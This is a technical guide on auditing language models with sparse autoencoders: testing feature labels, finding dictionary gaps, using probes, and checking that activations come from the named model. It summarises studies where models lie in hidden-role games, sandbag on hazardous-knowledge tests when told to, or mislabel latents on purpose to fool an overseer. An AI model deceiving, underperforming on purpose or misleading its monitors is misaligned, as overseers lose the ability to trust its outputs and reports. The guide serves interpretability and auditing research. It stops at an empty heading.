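A hosted service is better for finding candidate latents. The user doesn't need a GPU or knowledge of the activation site, and an error in scale matters less when the user only wants a list of latents to examine further. A hosted service also makes it easier to steer a 70-billion-parameter model.

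Local encoding is better when a result depends on the latent values. Researchers who report that a latent was active on 12% of one group of texts and 3% of another need to know that the dictionary reconstructs both groups about equally well, and checking this requires the activations. Local encoding also suits long conversations, comparisons between dictionaries, and work that others should be able to repeat after a hosted service closes.

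The texts alone can determine which option to use. Confidential documents shouldn't go to a service that stores results, and an auditor may need prompts that a service blocks. Goodfire wrote in its safety overview for Ember that it monitored and filtered user inputs and model outputs. A test of harmful requests could therefore have measured the filter as well as the model.

For Goodfire's 70B dictionary, it makes sense to use both Neuronpedia and local encoding. The release has no reference outputs and leaves the normalization constant unclear, but Neuronpedia runs the same weights. A user can send it a few short texts, note the values of a dozen latents at each token, and encode the same tokens locally with each plausible combination of layer and constant. If one combination reproduces Neuronpedia's values to within rounding, the user has found Neuronpedia's settings. Those settings may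 be guesses, so the user should still compute FVU and L0 from the local activations before adopting them.

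## Testing whether feature labels hold

Once the activations are encoded correctly, the user has a list of numbered latents and their values. The user needs feature labels to connect those latents to concepts such as fraud or French grammar. A dictionary has too many latents for people to label by hand, so language models write nearly all public labels.

### How a language model writes and scores a label

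For Gemma Scope 2, Google showed a language model some sequences on which a latent fires and some on which it doesn't, and asked it to explain the latent. Google then gave the model that explanation with a shuffled list of both kinds of sequence, and asked which ones the latent fires on. The score measures how well the model sorts them. If the latent fires on half the sequences, guessing gives 0.5.

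In Google's results for four layers of Gemma 3 1B, latents that fire often scored slightly lower than rare ones, probably because they respond to more varied text, which is harder to describe in one phrase. Wider dictionaries and higher L0 had no significant effect on the scores.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) uses a more demanding test. It groups documents by the latent's highest value in each, with a separate group for documents where the latent never fires. A Gemini model writes a description of at most 20 words from 10 documents, then uses it to guess which group each of 50 documents came from. The score is the rank correlation between the guesses and the true groups, so a good label has to help Gemini predict how strongly the latent fires as well as whether it fires.

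Some labels have no score. On Neuronpedia, the label for latent 45,033 of Goodfire's 70B dictionary is "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres", with "No Scores" beside it. The four items are a fashion brand, a German word for a set of teeth, electric bicycles and the French for "trees". In one snapshot, the page also showed "No Known Activations", so a visitor had neither a score nor an example with which to check the label. Yet the page lists a density of 0.158%, which would be about 2,000 firings over its 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens.

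### Why a high score can mislead

A latent's strongest activations may differ from its typical ones. Suppose a latent has values above 20 only on the names of banks, but values between 2 and 5 on many unrelated words. A model shown only the top examples will label it "names of banks". If the scoring test also takes its firing examples from the top, the label will score almost perfectly, even if most firings are on unrelated words. Sampling from the whole range of values, as Dugan and colleagues do, would expose the problem.

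Tests with equal numbers of positive and negative examples also don't reflect how rare most concepts are. Suppose a concept occurs on 1,000 of 1,000,000 tokens, and a latent fires on 80% of those tokens and on 0.5% of the other 999,000. The latent fires correctly 800 times and falsely 4,995 times, so only 14% of its firings are correct. On a balanced set of tokens, the same latent would be right about 90% of the time, the average of 80% and 99.5%.

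The latent's recall is the share of concept tokens on which it fires, here 80%. Its precision is the share of its firings that are on concept tokens, here 14%. Precision also depends on how often the concept occurs in the text. If it occurred on 100,000 of the million tokens, precision would be about 95% with the same miss and false-positive rates.

Many studies take a latent's highest value anywhere in a text, so a single false firing can affect the result, and longer texts are more likely to contain one. If a latent fired falsely on 0.5% of tokens and the firings were independent, about 63% of 200-token texts without the concept would contain at least one false firing. In practice, false firings tend to cluster, so the true share would be lower, but it could still be large.

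Labels can also be too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026), a paper on a method for writing better labels, compares its own label for latent 1,943 with Neuronpedia's. Neuronpedia's label describes web development instructions, but texts written from that label did not activate the latent at all. The latent activates on code in the programming language Dart. Another latent was labeled as being about third-person singular verbs, but it actually activates on the word "Hates" in film titles.

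A broad label can still score well. If every firing sequence contains Dart code and the other sequences are random text, a model sorting them by the label "web development" will get nearly all of them right. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports the criticism that scores depend too much on recall, which lets broad labels do well even when they are inaccurate. Here, recall is the share of the latent's activations that the label covers. This is the same quantity as the latent's precision, defined above, so a reader comparing papers has to check whether a figure describes the label or the latent.

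Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often latents miss text that should activate them. For each latent they took from a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating examples and had it write 10 similar texts. Of the 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

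Bad imitations don't explain these misses. Human raters, who did not know where each text came from, judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. One known cause is absorption, in which, for example, a latent for mathematics doesn't activate on algebra because a more specific latent activates instead.

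Tian and colleagues found poor sensitivity in about 6% of high-scoring latents, but that figure doesn't cover most of the dictionary. They began with 10,000 latents and kept only 2,061, leaving out rare latents and those that stopped firing on shortened examples. In early trials, they also found that adding an automated label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general.

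Even an accurate description of when a latent fires doesn't establish what the latent does in the model. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested latents that fire more on written reasoning than on other text, with 100 candidates from each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each latent, they inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate it into text without reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded, depending on the combination.

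For the remaining candidates, a language model wrote non-reasoning texts that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. No latent passed every test. The design favours finding a token effect, because Ma and colleagues classified each latent by its strongest response across several ways of inserting tokens. Their definition of a reasoning latent is also strict. Still, a latent that detects the word "wait" could separate reasoning from other text very well. Turning it up could also make the model write "wait" more often, even if the latent played no part in the reasoning.

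Human review catches some of these faults. In *DECODE* (2026), three experts sorted latents into five diagnostic categories and found dictionary failures that an automatic baseline had classed as valid. On a reference set of 233 latents, the experts' labels had a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over categories) of 0.60–0.65, compared with 0.23–0.29 for labels carried over from automatic labelling.

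All of this assumes an honest labeller, while *Deceptive Automated Interpretability* (2025) considers language models that mislabel latents on purpose to fool an overseer.

### The Secret Agenda study

Labels about deception attract particular interest because a latent that fired whenever a model lied would help detect lies. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested such labels with a game that rewards lying, adapted from the board game Secret Hitler. A model receives a transcript of five finished rounds and the start of a sixth, in which it is the hidden Fascist Leader and will win if the others elect it president. Two players ask whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying but specify that nobody enforces the ban.

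All 38 models lied at least once. The rate varied, with Grok 3 lying in only 2 of 10 trials. The prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, so the result is weak evidence about whether models lie without encouragement.

DeLeeuw and colleagues then looked at a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,384 latents. Four latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not fire in most of the lies. Only latent 5,665, about secrecy, fired reliably. Some of these lies came from an earlier study in which GPT-4 played a stock trader who concealed insider trading. In those cases, Gemma was reading another model's lie, so a latent for the act of lying might not be expected to fire.

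They also steered Llama 3.3 70B through Goodfire's dashboard, setting more than 100 latents to values from −1 to +1. Most of these latents had labels about deception, identity or concealment. The model kept lying, even with the latent "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" set to either extreme. By contrast, steering a latent about bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

The main text says that no deception latent prevented lying, but an appendix lists three exceptions. Suppressing three latents at once occasionally stopped the lies, though the text became much less coherent. Turning up the latent labeled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions. Turning up the one labeled "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise wouldn't have.

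The extreme settings make all these results harder to interpret. In Goodfire's pirate-speech demonstration, a strength of 1 caused many factual errors, so a setting of ±1 may disrupt the model before it affects lying specifically. DeLeeuw and colleagues also give sample outputs instead of a lying rate for each latent and strength, so a latent that cut lying from 95% to 70% of games could have looked like a failure.

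The second half of the study had a more positive result. DeLeeuw and colleagues gave 149 prompts to a 4-bit version of Llama 70B, each tempting it to trade on inside information. They classified the responses by whether the model traded, found a trade without making it, or refused. They then encoded the material with Goodfire's dictionaries for the 8B and 70B models and plotted the latent values in two dimensions. With both dictionaries, the responses in which the model traded formed a separate cluster from those in which it refused.

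They conclude that unlabelled latents together carry information that the labelled deception latents miss. The experiment doesn't show that the labels caused the difference, because it also changed the task and used all latents at once instead of one at a time. The latents in the 8B dictionary also had labels, and the most discriminating ones included "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns". A response that places an order contains different words from a refusal, so latents for those words would separate the two without any information about ethics or deception. A plot also doesn't measure accuracy on new responses.

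Most models in the game had only 2 to 30 trials, so DeLeeuw and colleagues omit confidence intervals. They also lost some records when a chat service closed. The insider-trading part used 4-bit weights, which is a further concern because Duan measured damage to latents at that precision. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

If the deception latents are mostly inactive during lies, the labels may be wrong. A latent labelled "deception" may respond to discussions of deception, while the latent that does track lying has some unrelated label. The dictionary may also have no latent that tracks lying, because the model spreads the information over many directions or because training missed it. Or the model may not represent a bluff in a game as deception at all.

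A researcher could distinguish between the first two explanations by collecting lies and honest answers from the same game, finding the latents that best separate them, and testing those latents on new games. If one still separates lies from honest answers, the problem was the labels. If none does but a classifier trained on the raw activations does, the activations contain the information but the dictionary has no single latent for it. DeLeeuw and colleagues did not run this comparison on the game.

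### Where Goodfire's latents did better

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, came closer to that experiment. They had models play a game in which hidden impostors kill the other players, known as crewmates. They chose latents from Goodfire's API by comparing answers to factual questions under instructions to be honest or dishonest, rather than by their labels. Two of the latents distinguished impostors from crewmates well. This favours the view that useful latents exist and that labels are a poor way to find them, at least for detection. However, impostors also write about killing and hiding, so the latents may partly have detected those topics. Steering with these latents did not make the model lie less.

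In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) got a clear effect from steering with labelled latents, including the same "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" latent. They steered Llama 3.3 70B with random groups of two to four latents related to deception and roleplay, at strengths of 0.4 to 0.6 in either direction. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, the average truthfulness score was 0.44 with the latents suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. Scores were higher with suppression in 28 of 29 categories.

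Those two scores alone can't show whether suppression made the model more truthful or amplification made it less truthful. Goodfire's pirate latent, which has nothing to do with honesty, also caused false answers when turned up. A fair comparison needs the unsteered score and scores from steering unrelated latents at the same strengths.

Berg and colleagues also asked the model whether it was conscious, after a prompt that told it to focus on its own focus. Its answer was yes in 96% of trials with the latents suppressed and 16% with them amplified. They suggest that the model may be roleplaying when it denies being conscious. That inference fails if the labels don't describe what the latents do.

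*Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* did include unrelated latents. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. The experimenters told Llama 3.3 70B to get as many questions wrong as possible, which cut its accuracy on 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then steered the model with 15 of Goodfire's labelled latents and measured how much of the lost accuracy it recovered.

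| Intervention | Lost accuracy recovered | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage" | 24.7% | 26.2% |
| Suppress "Random selection probability word problems" | 26.3% | 26.9% |
| Amplify "Japanese emoticons and cutesy text expressions (kaomoji)" | about 21.8% | about 25.0% |
| Tell the model that it is not in an evaluation | 83.3% | 51.4% |

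The latent whose label describes sandbagging did no better than one about probability puzzles. The last column, which follows from the recovery rates, suggests that all three latents may have just disrupted the model's attempt to pick wrong answers, so that it answered more or less at random. The benchmark has four options per question, so random guessing gives 25%. Without the two unrelated latents for comparison, the first row would have looked like support for the label.

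Labels have a better record when the concept is a topic or style of text. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reuses 61,521 labels for latents in Goodfire's 70B dictionary to compare, cluster and search datasets. The researchers first checked each kind of analysis on datasets with known answers, and they rewrote some labels that needed improvement.

Filtering latents by label score can also work. Dugan and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written text from Gemma Scope latents, using only those whose labels scored above 0.7. With dictionaries fine-tuned on text from the task, the filter lowered the AUC on one test set only from 95.9 to 95.3 (50 is chance and 100 is perfect). With the original dictionaries, the AUC fell from 94.2 to 88.2. Both filtered classifiers beat a fine-tuned language model, which scored 85.6. The classifier uses the latents' values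 and not their labels, so its accuracy is evidence that the latents are useful, but the labels are still supported only by their scores.

### A protocol for testing a label

The test takes an afternoon for one latent, and a study that rests on a few labels should run it on each of them.

1. **Identify the latent.** Record the model, the dictionary and the latent's number, as *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) does. That paper treats Neuronpedia's descriptions only as a cross-check on labels made from the latent's strongest examples.
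2. **Write the test texts before looking at any activations.** Someone who has seen the top examples will tend to write more texts like them. The texts should include some with the concept, some without it, and near misses that share its words or setting.
3. **Fix a threshold.** Choose it on one half of the texts and measure on the other half. "Above zero" is acceptable if the report states it.
4. **Measure recall on the texts with the concept.** Vary the wording, and the language if the study covers several. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) audits public labels across languages, scripts and rewordings.
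5. **Measure precision on ordinary text from the intended use.** Run the latent on a large sample, draw about 100 firings at random from everything above the threshold, and have someone who can't see the values judge whether each is on the concept.
6. **Add controls to any steering test.** Include the unsteered model and several unrelated latents at the same strength, and check whether the output is still coherent.

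Near misses need the most thought, because the tester has to decide what the label means. For a latent labelled "deception", that could be the act of deceiving, the topic or the word itself.

| Test text | Should it fire, if the label means the act of lying? | What a wrong result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The model lies about its role in a game | Yes | The latent misses lies in games |
| The model gives an honest answer in the same game | No | It responds to the game |
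| A news report about a fraud trial | No | It responds to the topic |
| A dictionary entry for "deceive" | No | It responds to the word |
| A lie in plain words, such as a false delivery date | Yes | It needs obvious vocabulary |

The last row works only if the model has the true date in its context and states a different one. Otherwise the model may just be mistaken.

Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. Suppose a higher threshold in the earlier example halves recall to 40% but reduces false firings to 0.01% of other tokens. The latent then fires correctly on 400 tokens and falsely on about 100, so precision rises from 14% to 80%. Two studies that used different thresholds without stating them could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same latent.

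If the tester knows the recall r, the false-firing rate f and the share p of tokens with the concept, precision follows from

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Handwritten negatives are rarely enough to estimate f. If a latent never fires on 200 tokens without the concept, f could still be as high as about 1.5% at 95% confidence, assuming independent tokens. If recall is 80% and the concept occurs on one token in 1,000, precision could then be as low as 5%. If the latent never fires on 20,000 such tokens, f is at most about 0.015% and precision is at least 84% under the same assumptions. Step 5 avoids this calculation by sampling firings. If 14 of 100 sampled firings are correct, the 95% confidence interval for precision is about 9–22%, which is enough to reject the label as a description of most firings.

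The final report should give the latent's number beside every label, with recall, precision, threshold and sample sizes. DeLeeuw et al. and Berg et al. both steered Llama latents but identified them only by label. Ember's official labels are now offline, so both experiments are hard to repeat.

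## Finding out what the dictionary leaves out

A label test works only on a latent that exists. Suppose an auditor encodes a model's activations on a request for bomb-making instructions and finds no active latent for explosives. Either the model doesn't represent the concept at that site, or the dictionary has no latent for it. A missing latent is a real concern with Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, because the company removed some latents.

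### Latents removed on purpose

Safety researchers can email Goodfire to ask for the removed latents, according to the model card's note about "toxic features". Goodfire's safety page for Ember lists three categories of filtered latents: harmful or dangerous content, explicit material, and malicious behaviours. The filtering is meant to prevent misuse, which is a reasonable worry about a steering tool, since a user could turn up a latent for malicious behaviour as easily as one for pirate speech.

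This is a problem for auditors, who are most interested in these categories. Neither page gives the number of removed latents, their positions or the method of choosing them. If Goodfire chose them by label, wrong labels will have led it to remove some harmless latents and keep some harmful ones. Outside researchers later steered with a latent labelled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", so the filter left some latents about deception in place.

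The weights file may show how many latents Goodfire removed. If Goodfire overwrote them with zeros, a user can count the encoder rows or decoder columns that have zero length. If it deleted them, the dictionary will have fewer latents than the 65,536 that the file size suggests. Goodfire could also have silenced a latent with a very negative bias, which would make it look much like a latent that died in training.

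The number of public labels gives a weaker clue. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* used 61,521 labels for this dictionary, 4,015 fewer than 65,536. Some of the missing labels may belong to removed latents, but dead latents and failed labelling would leave gaps too.

### Concepts that training misses

Dictionaries also have unintended gaps. Training rewards a good reconstruction from few latents, and leaving out a rare concept adds little to the average error. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed this effect in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations whose underlying directions they knew. They built the activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. They then trained four kinds of dictionary with 3,200 latents each.

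The TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries all explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered only 7–9%. (In a Matryoshka dictionary, nested subsets of the latents are each trained to reconstruct the activation.) Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. In this experiment, the rarer half of the directions accounted for less than 1% of all activity, so a dictionary could omit them and still explain almost as much variance. Unlike these directions, real concepts don't occur independently, so the percentages may be different in a language model.

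A dictionary can also cover a concept without having a single latent for it. In splitting, several specific latents replace a general one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, with none for punctuation as a whole. In absorption, the general latent remains but fails to activate on some instances of the concept, so a latent for numbers may not activate on dates.

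The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose a number adds the direction w_1 to the activation and a date adds w_1 + w_2. If two latents have the columns w_1 and w_2, both must fire on a date. If the second column points along w_1 + w_2 instead, the second latent can reconstruct the date alone, just as well and with a lower penalty.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured both effects in Gemma Scope dictionaries, using the first letter of words as the concept. Adding a second latent clearly improved detection of words starting with L, a sign of splitting, but made little difference for N. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more absorption. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), mean absorption rates reach about 0.35. An auditor who watches one general latent should therefore also look for specific latents that fire in its place.

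What a dictionary leaves out also depends on the text it was trained on. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, trained a dictionary for Qwen2.5 7B on educational web pages. It explained 71.9% of the variance on general text but only 45.5% on Russian. A Llama Scope dictionary had a much smaller drop, from 67.2% to 65.7%.

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and text can learn different latents if their random seeds differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, counted a latent as shared if its encoder row and decoder column both had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries with about 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. Smaller dictionaries trained on Pythia 160M shared 42%. Across nine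 runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given run had no counterpart in any other run.

Some of these unshared latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. An autoencoder trained with another seed might lack this latent, and its user would have no way of knowing it was missing.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) reported more agreement in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the residual stream of GPT-2 and compared only the decoder columns. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Massive activations, which occur in GPT-2, may explain part of this instability.

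The unstable latents mattered less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing them raised the loss much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many to allow for the unstable latents' lower frequency. The unstable latents were also mostly about surface details such as word fragments. But together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so a concept without its own latent in one run may still be present as a combination of several latents. This is reassuring about reconstruction, but it doesn't help an auditor who looks up latents one by one.

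### Searching the reconstruction error

With raw activations, the user can search the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, for what the dictionary missed. This search can only succeed if the error contains more than noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark tested this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) by using a linear formula to predict the error from x for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries. The formula explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. They conclude that dictionaries mostly fail to learn large parts of activation space. On clinical text, *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found more of this linear structure in the errors of Gemma Scope dictionaries than in those of dictionaries trained on clinical text.

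A deliberately removed latent should leave a trace in the error. If latent i had the value f_i and the decoder column d_i, blanking it out takes f_i d_i away from the reconstruction, so

e_after = e_before + f_i d_i

On text that would have activated the latent, the error now points partly along d_i. (With TopK the formula is only approximate, because another latent takes the free place.)

The user can look for a particular concept by training a linear probe. The probe computes the score w·x + b from an activation x and predicts "yes" when the score is positive. Training finds the w and b that best separate labelled examples, and it requires far less data than training an SAE.

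Since x is the sum of x̂ and e, the score of a trained probe splits into two parts:

w·x + b = (w·x̂ + b) + w·e

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a case where the reconstruction preserved only 26% of a probe's margin and the other 74% was in the reconstruction error. Ablating the 50 latents that best reproduced the probe changed 32.7% of its predictions on the reconstruction but only 2.1% on the real activations. Someone who looked only at the latents would have wrongly concluded that those latents explained the probe.

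A fuller comparison uses separate probes trained on the activations, the latents and the error, using the same labelled texts. The table gives the most likely interpretation of each result.

| Probe on x | Probe on latents | Probe on e | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Fails | The dictionary captures the concept |
| Works | Fails | Works | The dictionary leaves the concept out |
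| Works | Works | Works | The dictionary captures part of it, or gets its strength wrong |
| Works | Fails | Fails | Neither part holds enough of it alone, or the probes on them need more examples |
| Fails | Works | Either | The encoder's thresholds make the concept easier to read, or the probe on latents has overfitted |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The site has no linear trace of the concept, or there are too few examples |

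A probe that works on the error doesn't prove that the dictionary has a gap. If the activation contains 10 units of a latent's direction and the latent has the value 8, the other 2 units remain in the error, where a probe may detect them. The second row is much better evidence of a gap because the probe on the latents fails there.

All the probes need testing on new texts. A linear probe on an activation of 8,192 numbers can fit almost any labelling of a thousand examples, including a random one. Retraining with shuffled labels shows what score to expect by chance. For the latents, the user can follow *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) and train the probe on only the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differ most between the two classes. The texts should include near misses, as in a label test, or the probe may learn the topic instead of the concept.

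Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran part of this comparison on harmful intent, a concept that matters to auditors. They trained probes to detect it in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on new datasets and on jailbreaks that weren't in the training set. The probe on activations had an AUC above 0.999 on the new material. A probe on the reconstruction scored only 0.0018 lower than the activation probe on familiar kinds of text but 0.048 lower on the new material, so testing only on familiar text would have hidden most of the loss. Fine-tuning the dictionary on chats reduced the larger gap only to 0.039.

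When a probe finds a concept missing from the dictionary, the result doesn't show whether someone removed the latent or training never produced it. It shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A probe also finds only the concept labeled in its training data.

The user can search the error without choosing a concept first by training a small second dictionary on it. Koriagin and colleagues did this with 1,024 latents and a billion tokens from each domain. Adding the second dictionary's output to the first raised the explained variance on Russian from 45.5% to 72.5% and hardly changed the results on general text. It used about five more active latents per token. Training on the error may not be essential, since adding 1,024 randomly initialised latents to the original dictionary did equally well on United Nations debates, with slightly more active latents.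 A billion activations from Llama 3.3 70B would take up about 16 TB, so either method is practical only for someone who can run the model locally.

### Whether dictionaries beat simpler methods

A probe on raw activations may find concepts that the latents miss. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes, which use the latents instead, add anything on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best method, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. They chose an SAE probe on 14 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also didn't help on average when examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong, and they often did worse than ordinary probes when the test text differed from the training text.

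*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports a similar result for deception. It compared probes on activations and on latents from one layer of Gemma 2 27B, and found no clear improvement from the latents. The main exception was a setting that mixed lying with pressure to cause harm, where some latent probes did better.

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests can tell a trained dictionary from a partly random one. They trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with either the encoder rows or the decoder columns fixed at random values. In a milder version, training could change the decoder columns, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting value.

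The restricted dictionaries scored close to the ordinary ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for the accuracy of automatic labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact about a subject without changing others. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the detection scores are close because, among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

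Calling the mildest version "random" is too strong, though, because a column with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned part of length 0.6. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so this leaves a lot of room for learning. Fully fixed decoder columns did much worse in some tests. The explained variance of a JumpReLU dictionary fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score of a BatchTopK dictionary fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Training therefore does achieve something, but a good label score is weak evidence that it has. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

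Negative results like these led Google DeepMind's team to give basic SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues had expected a probe on a few latents to generalise better than one on the whole activation, because it would have less chance to learn accidental patterns, but it generalised worse. They suggest several explanations, including that the dictionary lacks important directions and that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts. Other groups had also found that SAEs did worse than simple methods at steering and removing knowledge. Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them.

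Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 because it hoped others would find the dictionaries useful. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, training included a Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption and a penalty on latents that fire too often. These changes address known faults but don't guarantee that a given concept has a latent.

Defenders of SAEs reply that most of these tests use SAEs for the wrong job. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish acting on known concepts from discovering unknown ones. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already have thought of the concept. A dictionary can list candidate answers to a question such as which concepts predict a congressional speaker's party. Peng and colleagues accept that probes on activations will often be better at detection, because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activations.

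Smith and colleagues' experience supports this view. While checking their data, they found that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting them. They doubt they would have noticed this without the SAE unless they had read the data by hand. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in datasets by looking at the texts to which an ordinary probe gave the highest scores, so the SAE's advantage may be convenience.

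The defence applies to latents that fire. If a dictionary suggests a concept, the user can test it with a probe or on new text, and it doesn't matter much that other concepts are missing. But an auditor who reports that a model shows no sign of a concept is relying on the dictionary being complete, which neither side claims. To support that finding, the auditor needs to run a probe on the raw activations and report its score on new text.

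### Disclosure and second dictionaries

A provider can disclose much more about the latents it removes without releasing them. The most useful facts are how many it removed, in which categories, by what method, and whether it blanked or deleted them. If the provider also publishes the FVU and L0 before and after removal, users will know how much of the error to expect from the filter. A list of the removed positions would let an auditor tell a removed latent from a dead one.

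The file also needs a fixed version and a hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters the file. A user who records the hash can show later which dictionary a result came from. The hash doesn't show that the file is complete, but a provider could publish a second hash for the file of removed latents. Researchers who later get access could then check that they received the full original set.

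Using several dictionaries trained with different seeds reduces the risk of missing a latent by chance. If a concept gets its own latent in 30% of runs, the chance that five independent runs all miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If it gets one in only 2% of runs, that chance is about 90%, so more seeds help little with the least stable latents. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that combining the reconstructions of several SAEs is equivalent to joining their latents into one longer list. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the latents of several runs, dropped near-duplicates, and used the most reproducible ones to initialize a new dictionary of the original size. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.

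Dictionaries in one release may not be independent of each other. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that every Gemma Scope dictionary started from the same seed, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it seems. A wider dictionary is also a poor check on a narrower one. Engels and colleagues found that the larger Gemma Scope dictionaries mostly did poorly on the same tokens as the smaller ones.

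A dictionary from an independent party is a better check. Ideally, it is trained at the same site with a different seed and different text. It won't share the first provider's filter, and a user with raw activations can run both dictionaries on the same vectors. If a latent for explosives fires in the second dictionary but not in the first, the first has a gap. If none fires in either, both may have missed the concept for the same reason, such as its rarity in ordinary text, so the auditor still needs the probe.

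## Checking that the activations come from the named model

A probe, like a latent, describes only the model that produced the activations. If the provider ran a different model, or the right model on a different prompt, the findings will describe the wrong run even if the activations were encoded correctly.

Good reconstruction doesn't prove that the activations come from the named model. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* ran Google's sparse autoencoders on pruned models. Removing 30% of Gemma 2 2B's weights with WANDA raised FVU only from 0.267 to 0.283 and L0 from 89.4 to 93.1, changes that a different sample of text could also cause. Removing half of Gemma 3 1B's weights with the same method raised FVU from 0.011 to 0.024, which still looks excellent to anyone who doesn't know the baseline. Only cruder pruning caused an obvious change, lowering L0 from 11.4 to 4.5.

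That study didn't cover fine-tuning, but Chopra's fine-tuned models also kept activations close to the originals. A hidden system prompt is even harder to detect from FVU, because the activations still come from the right model and the dictionary should fit them as well as any others.

### Rerunning a model with open weights

If the weights are public, the user or a third party can run the model on the same token IDs and compare each vector with the one the provider returned. If the vectors agree to within rounding, which in bfloat16 means a relative difference of up to about 0.02, the returned vectors are what the named model computes on those tokens, regardless of whose machine produced them. A swapped model, a hidden prompt or an edited activation would normally cause a larger difference.

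The rerun takes less computing time than the original generation because the checker already has the response and can process all its tokens in one pass. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), such a pass often has three to five times the throughput of generation. A checker short of memory can again load the layers one at a time.

A checker can detect heavy quantization from very few tokens. In Activation-DiFR, one of the paper's two methods, the provider and the checker each multiply their activation by the same random matrix, which compresses it to between 2 and 32 numbers, and compare the results. With two tokens, this separated 4-bit models from unquantized ones with an AUC above 0.999. Quantizing only the stored attention keys and values to 8 bits was harder to detect and took up to about 20 tokens on the noisiest model. A user with the complete vectors has more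 information than these compressed versions contain, so comparing the vectors directly should work at least as well.

The checker should choose requests at random from real traffic, after the activations have arrived. Otherwise, a provider could recognise standard test prompts and run the named model only on those. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests, 30 random checks have a 96% chance of including at least one of those requests.

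### How TOPLOC compresses the evidence

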